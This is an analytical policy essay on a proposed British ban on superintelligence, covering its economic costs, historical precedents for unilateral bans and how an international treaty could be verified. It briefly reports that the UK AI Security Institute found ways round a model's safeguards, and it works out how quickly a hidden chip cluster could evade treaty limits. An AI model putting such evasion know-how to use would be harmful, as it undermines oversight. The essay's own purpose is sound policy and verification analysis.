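*Data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, lists £38.5 billion in pledged investment: £22 billion from Microsoft, £10 billion from Blackstone, £5 billion from Google and £1.5 billion from CoreWeave. Britain would lose less than that by banning superintelligence. Much of the money would presumably buy imported chips, and most of the buildings could still serve lawful customers because the Sobel bill puts no cap on compute. Investors might still worry about later rules, since the Home Secretary could extend the bill's monitoring to further resources through regulations that take effect unless MPs or peers vote them down.

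Electricity is a more immediate obstacle. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, when Britain had no ban and little prospect of one, and blamed energy costs and regulation. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* described British energy costs as the highest in Europe. In October, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the grid could not supply enough power for what was meant to be Britain's largest AI supercomputer. Later that month Microsoft left a British AI data centre project, possibly the same one, because of electricity delays (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*).

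OpenAI's complaint about regulation deserves some scepticism. It concerned copyright more than safety, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* quotes Lord Clement-Jones calling it "laughable", given that other European countries have similar copyright disputes. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, thought OpenAI was reducing its risks before selling shares to the public and perhaps pressing ministers for more support. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* noted that the company wasn't planning to expand its main Texas site either. It is therefore hard to know how much any one British law affects such decisions, though companies that complain about copyright rules would surely complain more about a law that could imprison their managers for life.

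Data centres also create fewer permanent jobs than their cost suggests. CITP cites American deals worth about $10 billion that received at least $811 million in tax breaks and produced an estimated 837 permanent jobs, or roughly $1 million of public money per job. Once a company has built a billion-euro data centre, it may employ only a few dozen technicians there.

Research jobs are the more serious loss. Senior researchers pay a lot of tax, train younger ones and sometimes start companies, and Britain could not easily attract them back if Parliament later repealed the ban. In LabourList, the Labour parliamentarian argues that a prohibition would redirect the industry's energy towards "genuinely valuable AI development". Some researchers would probably move to such work, especially those who want to stay in Britain. But the bill provides no money to help them switch, and an American laboratory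 might well pay them to continue their current research.

Most of the economic benefit of AI should survive a ban, because it comes from businesses and public services using AI, and they could still buy foreign models. The direct economic cost therefore looks bearable, as long as foreign companies keep selling to Britain and their governments keep allowing it.

### Dependence on American companies

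Britain already depends heavily on American technology. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. UKTN's *The UK’s AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) puts the British government's contracts with large American technology companies at an estimated £8 billion.

The June order showed the risk this dependence can carry. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer in the world, apparently because it could not quickly separate Americans from everyone else. A peer told the Lords that the company had been given less than 90 minutes. National Law Review called the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls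 without ever explaining them.

Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the shutdown with American attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which failed once the software was freely available everywhere. Anthropic's models run on its own servers, so it can cut off customers, which sellers of encryption software could not do. Free Chinese models are a partial substitute, but Lord Tarassenko warned against relying on them. He wanted the Alan Turing Institute to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars".

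A ban need not add much to this dependence at the frontier. Google DeepMind's models belong to an American parent, so Washington could presumably restrict them too. But the bill could get in the way of the cheap British alternative that Tarassenko proposed. Under ControlAI's clause on skills, the test is whether a system has meaningfully improved, regardless of how it compares with the best models in the world. The developers of a British model three years behind the Americans would still have to take precautions against its getting better at hacking, even if it brought nobody closer to superintelligence. The Home Secretary has to keep the burden proportionate to the risk, but in the draft this means the risk that a skill will improve. That risk may be high for a model far behind the frontier, even though the danger is low.

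### Friction with Washington

A British ban would mostly restrict American companies, which could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Trump's administration has long opposed strict AI rules and would probably object. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported in December 2025 that ControlAI's supporters were already urging the Prime Minister to resist American pressure.

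The United States could respond through trade. The two countries signed a technology agreement in September 2025, and TechRadar linked that month's announcements to £31 billion of technology investment in Britain. In December, American officials suspended the agreement in a dispute over issues such as food standards and Britain's tax on large digital companies. Those complaints had little to do with AI, which suggests a dispute about AI could likewise spread to trade in food or cars.

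Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that good relations have not protected Britain much. Its government was friendly to American AI companies in 2025 but still lost the technology agreement for a time, and British customers lost access to Mythos and Fable along with everyone else. Burnham's plan for the G20 already conflicts with Trump's position, so there will be some friction even without a ban. Only the additional friction a ban would cause should count against it, and nobody can reliably estimate that because it depends on how strongly Trump would object.

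### What AISI might lose

The minister told peers that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to test Mythos and Fable before their release. The government then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to tell companies and regulators how to prepare. Another peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards and that Anthropic had released Fable anyway, so he thought AISI needed a legal power to delay or block a release. Even without that power, early access gave Britain a warning it would not otherwise have had.

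The Sobel bill could put this access at risk, both because companies might resent the ban and because the bill would criminalise operating a superintelligence in Britain, with no general exemption for testing one. Inspectors acting under the bill could test AI systems, but the draft doesn't extend those powers to voluntary tests of a model that an American company has built abroad. If a company suspected that its new model met the bill's definition, its lawyers might tell it not to send the model to London, and AISI would miss the models it most needs to see.

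The inspections would also be a poor replacement for today's tests. AISI now tells developers what it has found, whereas under the draft ministers could disclose only general conclusions from an inspector's tests. That limit makes sense when the aim is to catch cheating, but it gives an honest developer little help in fixing a fault. Parliament could solve much of this problem by adding a short clause to protect voluntary testing, which the draft surprisingly lacks.

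American companies would have some reasons to keep cooperating. AISI's tests make their models safer, and its approval helps reassure nervous customers. Losing access to those models would weaken Britain's defences. It would also weaken Burnham's diplomacy, because the Prime Minister's Office is offering AISI's expertise to developers and other countries as part of his plan.

### Defence and cyber security

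The bill's rules on skills would make it harder to develop some tools in Britain that find weak points in a network, because these can help attackers as well as defenders. Meanwhile, the National Cyber Security Centre is receiving many more reports of AI-assisted attacks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* says the reports came from both public and private organisations. It also reports a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, that some hacking incidents in 2027 could be extremely severe.

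Defenders could still buy foreign tools, but a British bank under attack might then depend on a model that the US government could switch off within hours. This is perhaps the strongest practical objection to the precursor rules, because if the US cut off access while the rules restricted British developers, Britain could be without good tools when it most needed them.

Because the ban binds the Crown, the armed forces would face similar limits on their own work, which is already moving slowly. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence: UK Preparedness* (2026), a peer with a senior military background described high-technology companies as "in despair" at the slow progress of defence projects. A ban would be only one of several obstacles, but it would be odd to add it if China and Russia did not face one too.

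### Is superintelligence an asset at all?

Supporters of a ban answer most of these objections by arguing that Britain could not use superintelligence. Sobel told MPs that it would be "an entity in its own right", not a tool. If that is true, a country that gives it up loses nothing, however much it has spent on the research. The parliamentarian writing in LabourList wants Britain to have growth and powerful AI tools, and thinks it can have both without the one kind of system that no one can control.

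The government argued that leading in both developing and deploying AI protects Britain, according to Hersey (2026) in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*. But a country can use AI very well without training the most powerful models, and the Tony Blair Institute treats the two as separate ways to stay competitive. Britain's realistic ambitions are mostly in deployment, so it would lose rather little from a ban that covered only superintelligence.

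Supporters may be right that an uncontrollable system is no asset, but this argument is a weaker defence of the whole bill, because a program that finds software flaws, designs chips or runs experiments is clearly an asset. ControlAI's own writers make the same distinction when they discuss American policy.

### ControlAI's own distinction

Leahy and Alfour think it is good for a country to ban superintelligence on its own, because an uncontrollable system would threaten the country that built it. They oppose a one-sided US ban on building data centres, which they call "unilateral disarmament". Data centres are a precursor to superintelligence, but they also have many ordinary uses. For precursors, Leahy and Alfour want international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to take a "leap of faith".

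This is a sensible distinction, and the Sobel bill follows it only in part.

| Part of the bill | Does it fit the distinction? |
|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence itself | Yes. Leahy and Alfour want countries to do this alone. |
| Compute | Mostly. Suppliers must keep records, but Britain could go on building data centres. |
| Automated AI research | Doubtful. It is a precursor in the bill, and the ban on it would not wait for other countries. |
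| Hacking and the other listed skills | No. Developers must try to avoid improving them, whatever other countries do. |

Leahy and Alfour count compute and AI systems already in circulation as precursors, and say that the United States would hurt itself by banning any of them unilaterally. The same reasoning seems to apply to Britain. ControlAI might reply that Britain has less to lose, because it has so little of the world's compute and no realistic hope of leading the race. It could also argue that automated research is so close to superintelligence that banning one would achieve little without banning the other. This second argument is a reasonable defence of the clause on research, but a much weaker one of the rules on skills, which would apply to models far less capable than superintelligence.

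Another possible defence is that nobody could enforce a ban on superintelligence without the precursor rules. If so, a country that bans superintelligence on its own must also accept some of the one-sided restraint that Leahy and Alfour warn against. ControlAI would have to decide whether the ban matters more than avoiding that restraint.

Parliament could bring the bill closer to the distinction by banning superintelligence and automated research now and delaying the rules on skills until named countries had adopted similar ones. Besides changing the start date of those rules, MPs would have to amend the main offence and the test for recklessness, which also rely on the listed skills. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were open to narrower measures against risks to national security, so they might at least consider a bill like this.

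### What the benefit might be worth

A rough calculation shows why intelligent people disagree so sharply about whether these costs are worth paying. Suppose that

**benefit = L × (d + k × b)**

where

- L is what Britain would lose in a catastrophe
- d is the direct cut in the chance of catastrophe from banning the work in Britain
- k is how much the ban raises the chance of an effective international treaty
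- b is how much that treaty would cut the chance of catastrophe if it held.

These figures are only illustrative. Britain's national income is about £3 trillion a year, so fifty years of it gives an L of £150 trillion. If all the banned work moved abroad, d would be zero, and the whole benefit would come from the treaty.

| k | b | Benefit to Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | £75 billion |
| 1% | 1% | £15 billion |
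| 0.01% | 5% | £750 million |
| 0.01% | 1% | £150 million |
| −0.1% | 5% | −£7.5 billion |

Suppose that the ban cost Britain £5 billion in lost investment, research and trade. With b at 5%, the ban would be worth it if it raised the chance of a treaty by more than about 1 in 1,500. With b at 1%, it would have to raise that chance by more than 1 in 300. These are small probabilities, so a supporter does not have to believe that Britain is likely to succeed, but nobody can assume that a ban would raise the chance of a treaty by even that much.

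For a government that counts only Britain's losses, the dispute depends mostly on k and b, and less on L. Moving from the top row of the table to the fourth makes the benefit 500 times smaller without any change in L. Discounting future income by 3.5% a year would cut L to about £70 trillion. Counting the lives of people in other countries would make L vastly larger, and then even a tiny k would justify a ban, though some people will distrust any argument that multiplies an enormous loss by a probability nobody can measure.

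People disagree about b because they disagree about how great the danger is and whether a treaty could hold. LeCun would presumably put b near zero for the next few years, since he thinks superintelligence is a long way off. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and expects inspections to work might put b at 10% or more.

The direct effect, d, might not be exactly zero either. If enough London researchers gave up frontier work for the risk to fall by 1 in 100,000, that alone would be worth £1.5 billion. If the work moved somewhere less careful, d would be negative.

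The value of k depends on how much more a domestic ban would achieve than a British campaign without one. Burnham is already going to spend 2027 asking for an agreement on human control of AI, and he could call for a worldwide prohibition without passing one at home. A domestic ban might make Britain more credible, give other parliaments a text to copy, and counter the charge that Britain wants others to give up something it is keeping.

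A ban could also make a treaty less likely, in which case k would be negative. The US government might refuse to attend talks led by a country that had just threatened American executives with prison. AISI might lose the early access that makes other governments want to listen to it. Britain would have nothing left to offer in exchange for similar bans elsewhere. If Google moved its researchers to California and no other country followed Britain, opponents of a ban elsewhere could cite the result as a warning. Anyone who thinks k is positive needs a reason to expect other governments, including those with the most advanced laboratories, to copy Britain.

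## When one country's ban has spread to others

Supporters of a British ban on superintelligence hope that other countries would copy it. Britain has led, or tried to lead, campaigns of this kind before. It proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1968, and one was agreed within a few years. When it gave up cluster bombs in 2008, a treaty followed within days. Britain abolished its own slave trade in 1807, but ending the Atlantic trade took sixty years and a short war. It outlawed the cloning of babies in 2001, but the United Nations never agreed a binding treaty on cloning.

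### The slave trade

In 1792 Denmark decided to end its slave trade, before Britain did. The trade mattered little to its economy, and its ministers expected Britain and France to abolish theirs soon and then put pressure on smaller countries. Denmark was anticipating what the great powers would do, whereas campaigners hope that the great powers will follow Britain on AI.

Britain had far more to lose, since its ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape write in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that abolitionists expected other countries to copy the 1807 Act quickly. The United States banned imports of slaves in 1808, and by 1826 France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had all agreed to end the trade. But these countries resisted effective searches of their ships by the Royal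 Navy, so slave traders changed flags. Between 1811 and 1850, ships still carried an average of 525,000 slaves per decade, about a third fewer than in the 1790s.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years. The same share today would be about £53 billion a year. (The items in their table add up to 1.95%, so some presumably overlap.) About 5,000 British people also died, mostly of disease. The navy, diplomats and courts cost only 0.05% of national income, and most of the rest came from lost trade and more expensive sugar. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15%, while production in competing slave economies had more than tripled. This shift is perhaps the best historical support for the fear that banned AI work would move abroad.

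British shoppers then made the problem worse by buying foreign sugar. In 1846 Parliament ended the duties that had protected British colonial sugar from foreign competition. Brazil and Cuba grew more sugar with slave labour, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 slaves a year from West Africa, close to the peak. The Sobel bill would similarly let British customers keep buying AI models trained abroad, so their money could help pay for work that Britain had banned.

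Historians disagree about what ended the slave trade. At their height, British naval patrols occupied more than 14% of the fleet, and they freed some 150,000 people. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) judges the patrols only modestly successful and gives more weight to Brazil's 1850 law against the trade. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with eliminating about 80% of the trade. They include the effect of Brazil's decision in that figure because Brazil acted after British warships had entered its harbours and burned slave ships. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, emphasises treaties and the courts that enforced them. These mattered too, but Portugal agreed to a satisfactory treaty only after Parliament had authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without permission.

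Force worked much less well against stronger countries. French anger at British searches led to the suspension of a search agreement in 1845, and the navy backed down in Cuban waters in 1858 after American protests. The United States did not agree to mutual searches until 1862, during its civil war. Cuba banned imports in 1867, and the Atlantic trade did not return. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes a growing international consensus against slavery from the mid-1840s, so opinion changed, though it took decades.

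Kaufmann and Pape also found that campaigners had very little success persuading people in other countries. French abolitionists even had to distance themselves from their British allies. Britain persisted mainly because Protestant Dissenters, who strongly opposed slavery, often held the balance between its political parties. In 1833 nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, almost twice the number of British voters. About 71,000 people worldwide have signed the Statement on Superintelligence. A government that banned superintelligence would need voters who still supported the ban after other countries had ignored it for several years.

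### Biological weapons

Britain had much less to give up here, since it had closed its biological weapons programme in the 1950s, according to NTI, an American security organisation. On 6 August 1968 its disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, submitted a paper in Geneva proposing to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The historians Alex Spelling and Brian Balmer explain in *Remembering an overlooked treaty* (The Guardian, 2015) that Foreign Office researchers thought a biological ban was more achievable than a chemical one, partly because the United States was using herbicides and riot-control agents in Vietnam. Mulley told MPs that he had put forward a full draft treaty on 10 July 1969 (Hansard, 1969).

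The Soviet Union opposed Britain's proposal for a separate treaty on biological weapons, and many non-aligned states wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. In July 1969 the American ambassador said that his government was "not clear in our own minds" about a separate treaty, according to the history project CBW Events. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and decided to destroy the American stockpile whether or not a treaty followed. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, says this helped the British approach win acceptance. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates Moscow's change of position to 1971.

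The superpowers took over the final drafting and submitted identical texts on 5 August 1971. A headline from the next day, listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, reported that Britain had refused to sponsor the draft. Britain did co-sponsor a later version, which the UN General Assembly approved by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. In Hansard (1972), a minister called the treaty "the result of a British initiative", which is a fair description of how it began. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also credits the British paper with helping to end the impasse.

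Nixon's decision probably mattered more than Britain's draft, and he made it for American reasons. One stated reason, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, was that the weapons were unpredictable. The United States also had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it could manage without biological weapons.

By 2021 the convention had 183 parties (Tuzmukhamedov, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*), but it has never had inspections. Goldblat points out that states do not have to declare whether they possess the weapons. Any party can complain to the Security Council about a violation, but any permanent member can use its veto to protect the violator.

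The Soviet Union began massively expanding its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, and built the largest such programme in history. It declared that it had no biological weapons. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 60 people, the authorities blamed bad meat.

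Nixon's renunciation may not have reassured Moscow. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports on a history in which Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that Soviet officials increased anthrax production partly because they wrongly believed the Americans were still making it. American intelligence had apparently encouraged that belief by spreading false stories. A state that stops on its own therefore has to convince its rivals that it has stopped. Britain could do this fairly easily for its commercial AI laboratories, but less easily for secret military work that inspectors had no right to examine.

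### Cluster munitions

Britain was late to support a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Some of these bombs fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. After Israel used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon in 2006, a group of governments began talks in Oslo in February 2007 on a treaty to ban them. Campaigners widely regarded Britain as a leader among the states trying to weaken the treaty, according to The Daily Star's *Cluster Bombs Ban text agreed after British move*.

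On 28 May 2008, during the final conference in Dublin, Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster bombs. The government's statement, in Scoop's *Breakthrough On Cluster Bombs Draws Closer* (2008), said it had told its negotiators to support a complete ban on cluster bombs, including "those currently in service by the UK". The conference adopted a treaty banning the weapons two days later. The Monitor's *United Kingdom*, a report on how countries are carrying out the ban, says that Britain's decision had a "significant impact".

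Britain had influence over the cluster munitions ban because it was giving up weapons it used. Human Rights Watch's *UK Must Stop Clinging to Cluster Bombs* (2008) described it as the largest user of cluster munitions at the conference, a NATO member and America's closest ally. The sacrifice was mainly military. Gordon Brown overruled his defence chiefs, according to the journalist Colin Brown's *UK to scrap cluster bombs as call for world ban renewed* (2008). Cooke (2008) confirmed in a Foreign Office letter, included in *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*, that the forces had withdrawn every type from service, including the M85, which the new treaty prohibited.

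The Guardian (2008) reported that the United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan did not take part in the talks on banning cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025. Most of the countries that joined have kept to the ban, but it has not stopped the largest military powers from using or supplying the weapons. A superintelligence treaty with the same membership would leave out the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

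A ban can still affect what an ally does in the country that adopts it. One campaigner urged Gordon Brown to tell the Americans that they could no longer store cluster bombs in Britain, because the treaty banning the bombs also forbids helping others to stockpile them. A British ban on superintelligence would likewise cover American laboratories in London.

### Human cloning

Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act in December 2001, a few weeks after the High Court ruled that the existing law on embryos did not cover clones. The Act made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place a cloned embryo in a woman. Britain gave up almost nothing that it wanted, because scientists could still apply for licences to clone embryos for medical research (therapeutic cloning).

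Governments at the United Nations already agreed that nobody should clone a baby. Singapore's delegate said in the final debate, according to the UN record, that they were still unanimous on this. Treaty talks failed because many countries also wanted to ban therapeutic cloning, while others, including Britain, China and Japan, wanted to allow it. After four years of discussion, the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

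Britain voted against that declaration in March 2005. Its delegate objected that the reference to protecting "human life" could be read as a call for a total ban on cloning, including cloning for research. He said the Assembly had missed its chance to adopt a binding treaty on reproductive cloning because of the "intransigence" of countries that would not let others permit strictly controlled research. The health secretary, John Reid, said the vote would make no difference to British stem cell research, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

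The British Act probably deserves little credit for bans elsewhere. Germany had already banned cloning human embryos in 1990, and countries that banned it later had their own ethical and religious reasons. No one has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby, so the ban has held in practice, but the procedure would also be dangerous and very few people want it.

The cloning talks show that trying to ban too much can prevent a treaty. Countries agreed on the central ban but got no treaty because some insisted on a wider ban. In 1968, by contrast, Britain set aside chemical weapons, the harder problem, and had a treaty on biological weapons within four years. ControlAI's draft covers automated AI research and skills such as hacking as well as superintelligence. A government might agree that nobody should build a superintelligence but refuse to sign a treaty that restricted its own cyber defences.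 A narrow treaty would be easier to sign, though it might let developers get dangerously close to superintelligence before they broke it.

### The precedents Lord Hunt cites

Lord Hunt has cited history more than most of the campaign's supporters in Parliament have, but he has not used any of these four cases. Westminster Brief reported that in January he cited a nuclear treaty from the 1980s, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Mary Warnock's committee on fertility treatment.

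In a 1987 nuclear treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. It is a good example of bitter rivals reaching a deal with inspections, but Britain was not a party to it, and it collapsed in 2019. More than 98% of countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, negotiators did not finish it until 1993, 25 years after Britain had set chemical weapons aside, and Syria used chemical weapons even after joining.

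His account of Warnock's committee is less accurate. He said that it set a standard for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) long before science made it possible, but British doctors had delivered the first IVF baby in 1978, six years before the committee reported. He also said that scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, but researchers in Britain had grown them for about five days by 1971. The committee's 14-day limit on embryo research was still well ahead of the science, so his main point holds.

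In February Hunt added the treaties on nuclear proliferation, landmines and the arms trade, and said that Britain had played a central role in them. That overstates its role in the landmine treaty, which Canada led and Britain supported only after the 1997 election. The nuclear treaty lets five countries, including Britain, keep their weapons, and the arms trade treaty regulates sales without banning them. The ban on biological weapons would have been a better example of British influence, although the Soviet Union kept a weapons programme despite it.

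### What helped bans to spread

Five conditions seem to have made a difference, though no ban needed all of them.

| Condition | Slave trade | Biological weapons | Cluster munitions | Cloning | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain could force others to comply | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| States gave up little by joining | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Disputed |
| Others could detect violations | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
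| A leading power joined | Yes, Britain itself | Yes | No | No treaty | No |
| People found the practice shameful | Increasingly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

These scores are matters of judgement, but superintelligence does not get a clear "yes" on any of the five.

Britain can't coerce the United States or China as its navy coerced Brazil. No leading power has joined, and the Trump administration opposes even much weaker international rules. Violations would be partly detectable because the largest training runs need enormous data centres, but it is much harder to tell from outside what the computers are doing.

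The value of superintelligence to a state depends on whether anyone can control it. A 1969 UN report, which Goldblat summarises, warned that some chemical and biological weapons could not be confined to one place or time and might harm the attacker too. Campaigners make a similar argument about superintelligence. The Soviet Union kept building biological weapons despite that warning, and a government could likewise keep developing AI despite the campaigners' warnings.

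Public disgust at superintelligence is also weaker so far. Campaigners against cluster bombs could point to injured children in Lebanon, whereas superintelligence has no victims because nobody has built it. The AI incidents of 2026 have made the danger easier to imagine, but they mostly harmed computer systems.

The order of events matters for the Sobel bill. Parliament passed criminal laws against the slave trade and cloning first, and other countries were slow to follow or could not agree a treaty. With biological weapons and cluster munitions, Britain changed its policy, countries agreed a treaty, and Parliament then made the ban part of criminal law, in 1974 and 2010. These four cases give little support to the idea that a British criminal law would itself persuade other governments. They can't show that legislating first does harm, because the bans on the slave trade and cloning faced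 other obstacles.

Both successful treaties are evidence for some British restraint. Britain had already ended its biological programme when it proposed the ban, and it gave up its cluster bombs before the Dublin conference finished. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be for Britain to call for an international prohibition while promising that no part of the British state would try to build superintelligence. Ministers could make that promise without an Act of Parliament, but it would bind only the government. It would also be a smaller concession than giving up cluster bombs was, because Britain is not among the leading AI developers.

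### Where the comparison fails

Most of these bans did not threaten a large and growing industry. Cluster bombs and germ weapons earned companies little outside defence contracts, and cloning babies earned them nothing. The slave trade was the exception, and it took by far the longest to end. American technology companies are spending enormous sums on AI, and their investors expect a return. Many of the profits could come from AI short of superintelligence, which should make a ban on superintelligence alone easier to accept, but the companies would still resist a limit on what they could develop.

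The older campaigns also had more time. The biological weapons treaty came into force more than six years after the British paper that proposed it. Negotiators on cluster munitions took about 15 months to agree a text, even though the most difficult countries did not take part. Burnham wants G20 leaders to adopt his compact within a year of his announcement, and told MPs that even this would be too late. If AI systems begin to design their successors, a treaty that took six years might come into force after superintelligence had already been built.

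The greatest difference is the harm a single violator could do. Brazil's continued import of slaves did not undo the good Britain had done by stopping, and campaigners could fail for forty years and still succeed in the end. One uncontrolled superintelligence could harm every country, including those that had kept the ban, and they might get no second chance.

Suppose that two leading states each have a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe, three weaker states each have a 1% chance, and the risks are independent. If only the weaker states stop, the total risk falls from about 21% to 19%, whereas it falls to 3% if only the leaders stop. On these invented figures, a treaty without the United States and China would be worth having mainly if it made them more likely to join.

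## How an agreement could be checked

A single hidden project could defeat a treaty on superintelligence, so neither the United States nor China is likely to stop just because the other promises to. In the trust game described earlier, each would hold back only if it were confident enough that its rival would too. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and still ran a secret programme to make them, so a signature alone would not provide that confidence.

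A system of checks can miss some breaches, but it must reveal serious cheating early enough for others to respond, without exposing everything else the inspected state wants to keep private. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, treats this conflict between proof and secrecy as the central problem.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of checking compliance into tasks based on tracking the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Each side needs to know where its rival's existing chips are, where new ones go after they leave the factory, and what the chips at known sites are doing. If the treaty also restricts research, each side needs some idea of what the other's scientists are working on.

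### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

One of the most detailed designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles with a commentary on each. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence until scientists can build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would form an executive council, and a technical body would do the daily work. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

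The draft's main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, which is written as a power of ten (10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros).

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only listed methods |
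| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, though the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³ in further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

Scher and colleagues propose limiting the number of operations used to train a model. They would rather limit what the model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, and operations are fairly easy to count. They set the main limit slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. The limit is low partly because nobody knows where the danger begins, and partly because better training methods could produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

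Under the next set of rules, anyone with a chip cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors would watch the destruction of broken ones. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely.

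New chips should be easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. States outside the treaty would normally be refused both chips and chip-making equipment, which would give them a reason to join.

Inspectors at declared sites would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some jobs to check whether the operator had described them honestly. With 2025 methods, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slower cables could prevent most training while still allowing finished models to run. The operator would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not identify.

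The draft also bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban covers methods for spreading training across many small sites and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

### Surprise inspections and responses to cheating

A member that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Each country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right, but none has ever used it, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

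The draft's inspection rules have a serious weakness. The council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The accused country must also approve the inspectors. The biological weapons treaty has much the same problem because it relies on the Security Council. Refusing an inspection would look very suspicious, and both countries would run their own intelligence operations alongside the treaty. Even so, a veto is least acceptable for the United States and China because they are the two states most able to break the rules.

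If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the others would promise not to retaliate. This resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but a published limit would give states a clearer idea of what would provoke an attack. A nuclear-armed country seems unlikely to keep that promise after someone bombed its data centre, though the threat might still discourage weaker countries.

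A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the precedents they could easily find. They also point out that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and accepted sanctions in order to build a bomb.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

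Suppose that a government hides 1,000 H100s and starts training a new model. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, or about twice as many with the less precise 8-bit numbers. If the government uses 8-bit numbers and gets half the theoretical speed, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic", the sum is:

1,000 chips × 1,978 trillion × 50% ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

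10²⁴ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1 million seconds, or 11.7 days

With 16-bit numbers it would take about 23 days. The table shows the same 8-bit calculation for other clusters, and the date by which governments should have found them under the draft's timetable.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | When governments should have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
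| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the expected date of discovery is about when the cluster could reach the limit. This leaves almost no margin for delay if officials are slow or a government does not want to find its own secret project.

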